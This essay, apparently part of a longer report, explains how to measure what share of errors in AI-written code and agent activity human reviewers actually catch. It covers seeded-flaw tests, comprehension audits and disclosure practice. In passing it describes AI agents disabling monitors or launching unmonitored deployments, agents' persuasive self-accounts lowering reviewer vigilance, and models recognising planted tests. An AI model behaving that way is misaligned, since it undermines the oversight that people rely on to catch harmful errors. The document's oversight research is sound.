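Risk weights can also change which review policy looks better. Suppose a team's reviewers catch 30% of errors if they read every change, but 50% of the errors in the riskier half if they skip the safer half and spend more time on the rest. With equal weights, reading everything scores 30% and skipping the safer half scores 25%. If the riskier half contains 84.6% of the serious errors, as in Abreu and colleagues' ranking, skipping the safer half scores 42%.

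*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets some low-risk changes into the codebase without human review once they have passed automated checks. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at one third the rate. These rates are weak evidence of how well the automated checks work, since the system was designed to pick safe changes. But they show how much a team's definition of a serious error can affect the weighting. If half of all changes were of this kind, they would carry 2% of the total weight when the team counts incidents and 25% when it counts reverts.

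### Where the weights come from

Past incidents are the most direct source of these weights. For *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), researchers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, used an AI model to extract the changes identified as causes in 377 incident reports, and experts checked the links for 2024. About 5% of production changes led to an incident. At that rate, 1,000 changes would cause about 50 incidents. If 25 of those incidents came from the riskiest 100 changes, each of those 100 would have a weight of 0.25, and each of the other 900 a weight of about 0.03.

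Incident records contain only the errors that got past review, so weights based on them give a type of change less weight the better people review it. Suppose two types of change each caused ten incidents, and reviewers catch half the errors in the first type but never look at the second. The first type had 20 errors before review and the second had 10. Weights based on incidents alone give a weighted coverage of 25%, but reviewers caught 10 of the 30 errors, or 33%. The team can correct for this by dividing each type's incidents by 1 minus its detection probability.

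A team with few incidents could start with a simple score. *Assay* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence about AI-written software, scores each module from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on how many commits touched the module in the past 90 days, up to 20, and half on how many other modules depend on it, up to 10. A module with 10 recent commits and 8 dependents scores ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.65.

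Such a score is good enough for deciding what to review first, but it makes a poor weight. A module that scores 0.8 doesn't necessarily have twice as many serious errors as one that scores 0.4. A module with no recent commits and no dependents scores zero, so an unreviewed change to it would not lower the weighted figure. A team using such a score should compare the scores with its incidents as they accumulate, and until then describe the weighted figure as the share of risk points covered, not the share of errors caught.

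The team should set each change's weight before anyone reviews it, whatever the source of the weight. If the team labels changes high-risk only after a reviewer finds a problem in them, carefully reviewed changes gain weight and the figure rises even though review hasn't improved.

### When to recheck the inputs

A spreadsheet will keep producing a weighted figure long after its hit rates are out of date. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports a similar problem that researchers at Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI identified in how AI companies monitor their own coding agents. When a company switches to a new model, the monitoring system keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

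| What changed | Inputs to recheck |
|---|---|
| The AI model that writes the work | Hit rates, using seeds made from the new model's own mistakes; the expected number of serious errors in each type of output |
| The reviewers, their workload or their tools | Hit rates for each kind of review, especially silent approvals; the detection curve; the chain's hit rate if the AI reviewer changed |
| The mix of work | The share of outputs that gets each kind of review; the weights; whether the total still includes everything the AI produced |

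A new model can change how well reviewers catch errors, as well as the errors themselves. Help Net Security notes that an AI agent submits its own account of its work along with its code, and that reviewers tend to go along with that account. If a new model writes more convincing explanations, the hit rate could fall even with the same reviewers and the same kinds of change. Seeds should therefore come with an explanation written by the new model.

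A single setting can change the mix of work that reviewers see. Meta at one point let the safest 50% of code changes qualify for its automated route, up from the safest 25%. Raising the threshold immediately removes easy work from the human queue, so reviewers' hit rate on the old mix probably won't hold for what remains. Code changes can also get larger. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request went from 35 to 61 lines in about a year, so a reviewer who spent the same time on each would probably have caught a smaller share of the errors.

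Outputs that skip review must stay in the total, with a detection probability of either zero or the measured detection rate of the automated checks. They are easy to miss when they never appear in the review log. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep a list of what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, which can help prevent this. Whenever the list allows AI systems to do something new without approval, the team should check that those outputs are still counted.

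Some inputs change gradually, with no single event to prompt a recheck. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that as AI-written code and tests accumulate, reviewers start to use them as the standard for what looks normal, so a model's consistent blind spots can become part of the tests meant to catch them. A team should therefore also retest on a schedule. At ten seeds a week, the 70 in the example take seven weeks to collect. A team that adopts a new model every few months would often be reporting hit rates measured partly on the previous one, so it should give the test's date and model beside the figure.

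## Reporting the figure so that outsiders can check it

No AI company appears to publish its detection-weighted coverage. The nearest public figures measure how much of the activity of companies' AI agents people look at, and readers can easily mistake them for figures on code review. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

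### What AI companies disclose now

An AI agent working inside one of these companies leaves a transcript, also called a trajectory, of the messages, commands and file changes in each session. Automated monitors read the transcripts and flag any that look harmful, and people review a few of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the companies' own statements that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity.

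Their figure for Anthropic combines three numbers that the company published in its August 2026 Risk Report and in a post on the pace of AI development. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of that total, or one in every one to two million. These numbers cover only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most.

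Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 OpenAI post that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the company's internal coding trajectories (0.001% to 0.01%) went to people for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share. But the two companies choose what to monitor and what to pass on differently, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's staff check more.

Neither share measures code review. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists monitoring of the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, separately from monitoring of pull requests. An engineer can approve an agent's pull request without opening the transcript behind it, and someone can read the transcript without judging the code. The two kinds of review would also find different problems, since an agent can switch off a monitor while it works and still submit correct code, or behave well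 and submit code with a bug.

The companies have said less about how carefully people read the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there. In the safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also reviewed the measurements that both companies publish about automated research and found that none covers how well staff understand the work. Neither company has proposed a level at which any of these measurements would trigger a limit.

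### What a share of one in a million can mean

People who read a tiny share of transcripts can detect serious misconduct well or hardly at all. Suppose 100 of 50 million transcripts contain serious misconduct, and people read 50 transcripts, or one in a million. Monitors flag 80 of the 100, later filtering places 30 of these among the 50 that people read, and people recognise 24. If each transcript is weighted by the serious misconduct expected in it, detection-weighted coverage is 24%. If the filtering instead places only two among the 50 and people recognise one, weighted coverage is 1%.

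The result depends on how well each stage selects and recognises bad transcripts, but the companies have published little about the last stages. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before a person sees any. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

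Some activity also goes unmonitored. OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in most deployment settings, and its agents have occasionally launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If a tenth of the misconduct in the example took place outside the monitored platform, weighted coverage across all activity would be 0.9 × 24% ≈ 22%. Readers can make that correction only if the company estimates how much activity goes unmonitored.

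### Planting flaws across all the work

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' activity. Each company would report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If the flaws are placed at random, that share is 100% minus detection-weighted coverage. Some flaws will land in work that nobody reviews and go uncaught, so the test accounts for gaps in coverage without anyone multiplying a hit rate by a review rate. If a company plants 200 flaws and 170 get through, its weighted coverage is 15%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 21%.

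Planting flaws in the full stream of work is the most direct way to measure the figure, but it gives little information about the human reviewers. At a company where people read 50 transcripts a week out of 50 million, most planted flaws would be caught by the automated stages or pass unnoticed, and people might see a handful. To measure how often people catch flaws, the organisers would also have to add flawed transcripts to the small pile that people read. At five a week, they would need ten weeks to collect 50 results, and about a tenth of the pile would be fake.

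Pistillo and colleagues point out that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. An automated monitor that recognises a planted flaw as a test inflates the figure just as a tipped-off reviewer does.

They also want companies to report the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A flag that arrives after the harm may be logged as a catch even though it came too late to prevent the harm. If reviewers catch 15% of serious errors but a third of those catches come after release, weighted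 coverage before release is 10%.

The delay could grow quickly in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept reading 50 transcripts a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. A company would presumably move more staff to the task, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, but they doubt this would be enough in a severe incident.

Their other seeded test covers large decisions, such as approving a costly training run. A company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and report the share that people overrule. The idea is sensible, but a company may make only a dozen such decisions a year. Two planted proposals would give it almost no information, and ten would waste a lot of senior staff's time.

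### Red-teaming and time tracking

Chan and colleagues propose a related experiment called oversight red-teaming. An organisation instructs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or inserting a backdoor, and reports the percentage of attempts that its oversight catches, in total and for each type of task. They rate its feasibility as low to moderate. The organisation needs an isolated copy of its working environment, a model prompted or trained to misbehave, and a way to record the attempts and detections.

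The experiment wouldn't show how often AI systems misbehave without being told to, and the isolated copy may be less realistic than the original. Bodkin and colleagues add that, as described, it mostly tests automated oversight. An organisation could include its reviewers in the experiment, but deliberate sabotage is only one kind of error. A reviewer who catches 40% of hidden backdoors may catch 70% of ordinary mistakes, or 20%, so the result belongs in the figure as the catch rate for one class of seeded errors.

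Chan and colleagues also propose measuring how researchers divide their time, a metric they rate as moderately feasible. Software would track what is on each researcher's screen, and an AI system would sort it into categories, one of which is reviewing AI-generated outputs. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time spent on each category. Chan and colleagues warn that the tracking raises privacy concerns and would miss work done away from the screen, such as thinking through a problem on a walk.

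Review time can't replace a hit rate, but it gives outsiders a ceiling on the share of errors caught, which they can compare with a company's claims. Suppose each researcher spends eight hours a week reviewing AI work, and the number of outputs to review rises from 20 a week to 50. The average time per output drops from 24 minutes to just under ten. On a detection curve with P = 80% and T = 10 minutes, reviewers who spread their time evenly would catch 73% of errors before the increase and 49% after it. If errors are spread evenly across outputs, uneven reviewing catches fewer of them, so 49% is the most this curve allows. A company that claimed to catch 70% would have to explain how, perhaps by showing that its reviewers are faster than the curve assumes or that its automated checks find the rest.

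Chan and colleagues' retrospectives trace defects back to the kind of review each output received, and could provide a check against real errors. But Chan and colleagues rate that information as moderately to highly sensitive, so companies have reasons not to publish it.

### Testing understanding instead

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether anyone responsible for a piece of work understands it. An independent auditor picks a *contribution*, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training method. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes across many pull requests. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They can divide the knowledge, as long as at least one of them understands each important part.

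The standard varies by subject. Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the implementation behaves, and to know the main findings and the analysis well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.

Unlike the metrics above, the proposal attaches consequences to a failed audit. The contributors stop developing the work, and any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the failure. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release and has to roll back the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues argue that metrics of automation and oversight arrive late and, unlike an audit grade, don't indicate when to stop.

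Understanding a change and detecting errors in it are separate abilities. An engineer may explain a change's design perfectly and still miss a reversed comparison in it, or spot the reversed comparison without knowing what the change is for. But understanding probably raises the ceiling P of the detection curve, because a reviewer who knows what the code should do can recognise errors that someone else would miss however often they reread it.

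An audit may also overstate how well contributors understood the work at the time of approval, since those who know that a meeting is coming can study first. Bodkin and colleagues might not mind, because they think that expecting an audit will make staff learn more about their own work. They cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more.

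Audits sample the work, so their results need intervals as well. If a tenth of a company's contributions would fail an audit, 20 audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. If 18 of 20 audited contributions pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate across all the company's work is about 70% to 97%. A company could report the pass rate and its interval beside its weighted coverage, but multiplying the pass rate by the coverage would give a number with no clear meaning.

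### The case for one figure

Nominal coverage rises whenever somebody clicks approve. In the earlier example of a month with 1,000 changes, people reviewed 68% of them and weighted coverage was 15.2%. Suppose the company told its staff to approve the other 320 changes too, and they did so without comment. Nominal coverage would rise from 68% to 100%, but weighted coverage would rise only to 0.21 × 50% + 0.79 × 10% = 18.4%, and even that assumes staff review the extra changes as attentively as those they already approve without comment.

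A single weighted figure also shows a trend that its parts can obscure. If nominal coverage rises while hit rates fall, managers may quote whichever part suits them, but the weighted figure shows which change mattered more. The trend is usually more certain than the level if the organisation keeps its method and seeded errors the same.

The main objection to weighted coverage is that very different situations can produce the same number. One company might review all its outputs and catch 30% of the errors, while another reviews 40% of its outputs and catches 75% of the errors in them. Weighted coverage is 30% at both, but the first company needs slower or better review and the second needs to review more.

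The figure also depends heavily on the seeded errors, since an easier mix raises it even if the reviewers haven't changed. Readers can correct for this only if the company publishes the mix and the hit rate for each class of error.

Comparing companies is the least safe use of the figure. Chan and colleagues note that companies may define human review as anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, and that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a complicated output. A ranking of companies by weighted coverage would therefore partly reflect differences in their definitions. The figure is worth publishing only alongside its components, and mainly for tracking one organisation over time.

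### Two decades of a similar figure in health

Effective coverage, the quality-adjusted health measure that Mexico adopted in 2001, became popular because counting clinic visits gave full credit for poor care. Discounting review coverage is appealing for the same reason, since a raw count gives full credit to reviews that miss errors. The problems with effective coverage are also instructive.

To measure quality, some researchers check whether a clinic has the right equipment and drugs, some check what the staff did, and others check whether patients recovered. Suppose 80% of pregnant women attend a clinic. If 90% of them go to clinics with a working blood-pressure monitor, effective coverage is 72%. If staff measure blood pressure and act on the result for only 60% of the women who attend, it is 48%. Both numbers could be reported as effective coverage. Similarly, a company could discount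 review coverage by whether reviewers had the specification open, how long they read or whether they caught seeded errors, but only the last of these measures detection.

The two parts of the health figure often come from different surveys. Households report who sought care, but the quality data come from separate visits to clinics, so researchers have to match people with clinics, sometimes only by region. If poorer patients go to worse clinics within a region, the regional average hides the difference. Weighted coverage has the same weakness when the hit rates come from the reviewers who happened to take part in the test but the log covers all reviewers. The report should therefore state which reviewers saw the seeds and what share of the month's reviews those reviewers did.

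A low effective coverage doesn't show what went wrong, which may be that people can't reach a clinic, or that the clinic has no drugs. One response among health researchers is to publish the steps as a cascade, with the loss at each one. The same can be done for review. For every 100 errors in the example month, the cascade might look like this:

| Step | Errors remaining in the chain |
|---|---|
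| Errors in the AI's outputs | 100 |
| In outputs that a person reviewed | 68 |
| Flagged by a reviewer | 15 |
| Fixed by the author after the flag | 13 |
| Fixed before release | 12 |

The largest loss in this cascade is between the second and third rows, where reviewers miss 53 errors in work they approved. Hiring more people to cover the unreviewed changes would address only the loss of 32 between the first and second rows.

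### How people could push the figure up

Once the figure affects a manager's bonus or a company's reputation, somebody will look for easy ways to raise it. If it relies on a detection curve based on review time, reviewers can raise it by leaving a change open on the screen. A review logged at 20 minutes instead of five is assigned a detection probability of 69% instead of 31%, whether or not the reviewer was at their desk. Excluding idle time helps until reviewers learn to scroll occasionally so that they appear active.

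Seeded errors can expose logged minutes that don't represent reading. Under the same curve, reviewers who log 20 minutes on each of 40 seeded errors should catch about 28. If they catch 14, the organisation should refit the curve or stop using it.

Other methods don't require anyone to falsify a log. Each of these raises the 15.2% in the example month although reviewers catch no more errors:

| What the company does | Weighted coverage | What would show it |
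|---|---|---|
| Leaves 300 of the 320 unreviewed changes out of the total as "automated" | 21.7% | A list of exclusions |
| Splits each of the 210 commented changes into two | 21.2% | Weighting by lines or by expected errors |
| Uses easier seeds, so that commented reviews score 68% | 19.0% | A hit rate for each class of seed |
| Tests every quarter and publishes the best of four results | About 18% | A commitment to publish every result |

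The problem in the last row can arise without bad intent. With a standard error of about three points, the best of four tests will be about three points above the truth on average, and a company may sincerely believe that its best quarter was the one when it finally ran the test properly. Chan and colleagues warn that organisations with strong detection rates might share their results selectively. Readers would then see only good figures and could not tell how many bad ones went unpublished.

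Nominal coverage is also easy to game, since anyone can raise it by approving more work. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to avoid tying the weighted figure to pass marks or pay, but not a reason to prefer nominal coverage. If a regulator set a minimum of 15%, a company whose true figure is 17% would fail by chance about a quarter of the time, given the same standard error, and so would have good reason to choose easier seeds.

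### What a credible report would contain

The table shows a possible disclosure for the example month. The counts of changes and seeds are the ones used earlier, and the other entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1,000 merged changes with any AI-written part; 60 more on an unlogged platform left out | Count the 60 as unreviewed, which gives 14.3% |
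| Kinds of review | 21% likely to draw a comment, 47% likely to get a silent approval, 32% not reviewed | See that nominal coverage is 68% |
| Seeded results | 20 of 40 caught in the first group, 3 of 30 in the second | Recalculate the 15.2% |
| False alarms | 4 of 80 sound outputs, judged by a third engineer | Check that reviewers aren't flagging everything |
| Interval | 10.5% to 22.6%, from chance in the seeded tests only | Judge whether a later change is real |
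| Seed mix | 30 logic mistakes, 20 missing checks, 20 broken conventions, with a hit rate for each | Apply a different mix |
| Who planted the seeds | Two engineers outside the team; reviewers knew that testing was under way | Judge the risk of tip-offs |
| Seeds removed | 4 withdrawn before anyone reviewed them; none after | Check that no misses disappeared |
| Real errors | A second review puts commented reviews at 38%, not 50% | Recalculate the figure as 12.7% |
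| Date and model | Seeds made by the model in use that month | See when the hit rates are out of date |

Here the second review gives the lower rate, so 12.7% belongs in the headline unless the company can explain the gap. If the company prints 15.2% at the top and 12.7% in a table, most readers will come away with the wrong number, even though both are disclosed.

The company should set its rules before the period begins, including what counts as an output, how long a pause ends a review, how it chooses the seeds, and when it will publish. When it needs to change a rule, it should calculate at least one period under both the old and new versions, so that readers can separate a change in the method from a change in the reviewing.

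One simple technique makes it hard to drop inconvenient seeds after the test. Before the test, the company lists every seed and its location in a file and publishes a *cryptographic hash* of that file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. After the test, it gives the file to an auditor, who recomputes the code and confirms that it matches. The code reveals nothing about the seeds beforehand. It doesn't prove that the seeds were difficult, and a company could publish several codes and use only one of the files, so the auditor should have a record of every published code.

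Publishing some of this information could do harm. If a report shows that reviewers catch 5% of a certain kind of backdoor, anyone planning to insert one learns which kind to use. Chan and colleagues note that overall detection rates are less sensitive than breakdowns that reveal specific methods of attack, and suggest that companies share some metrics only with auditors or government officials. A company could publish the broad classes in the table and share the finer ones only with its auditor. It should also avoid reporting results for groups so small that colleagues could work out an individual reviewer's score.

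### Who checks the checkers

An outside auditor should at least recalculate the figure from the raw log, ask a sample of reviewers what they did before approving, and plant some errors that the company hasn't seen. Airport screeners, after all, did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests.

Suppose a company measures a hit rate of 50% on 40 seeds, but reviewers catch only 8 of an auditor's 30 seeds, or 27%. If the true hit rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, only about one time in twenty, so the company's seeds were probably easier or its reviewers knew about them. If the auditor had planted only ten seeds and reviewers had caught three, the hit rate would have been nearly as low but would have been very weak evidence of a real difference.

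The reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show how this could work for AI companies. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. It published two versions of its review, one of the text it originally received and one that anticipated changes to the public version, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended that readers use the first. An outside check is far more informative when readers can see the auditor's assessment of both the original and the revised text.

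METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows how much an outsider has to take on trust. Anthropic gave the reviewers a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen of their questions, but the report relied substantially on evidence that isn't public. METR tried to mark where such evidence informed its own conclusions. Readers of a coverage figure would be in a similar position, since they will never see the review log.

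An auditor's access can also shrink during the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. Auditors of review coverage should therefore agree on access in writing before starting, and their published review should list anything they asked for and didn't get.

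An auditor of review coverage needs access to the development process, the underlying code and the people involved, which current standards for auditors would not guarantee. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the other three.

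### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include many that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what they can and can't do, notice malfunctions, override the output and stop the system. Overseers should also be aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output.

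The article sets no hit rate, minimum review time or share of outputs that people must check. Bodkin and colleagues observe that it also doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Its closest rule to a numerical standard covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule sets the number of reviewers, who can still make the same mistake.

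A company that uses AI to rank job applicants could offer its weighted coverage as evidence that its oversight works, but the Act doesn't require it. The article doesn't cover most AI-written code, because coding assistants usually aren't high-risk systems.

Certification doesn't fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues explain that its audits check whether management processes exist, not whether the staff understand the work. Banks are more used to outsiders examining their mathematical models, but the 2026 revision of the US supervisory guidance on such models excludes generative and agentic AI.

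Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws on advanced AI largely do not require companies to disclose how much review they have handed to AI systems. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to write a reporting standard, starting from their seeded tests. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended that the state require companies to report automation levels, which describe how much of the work AI does. A company could fully comply with such a requirement without measuring whether its reviewers catch errors.
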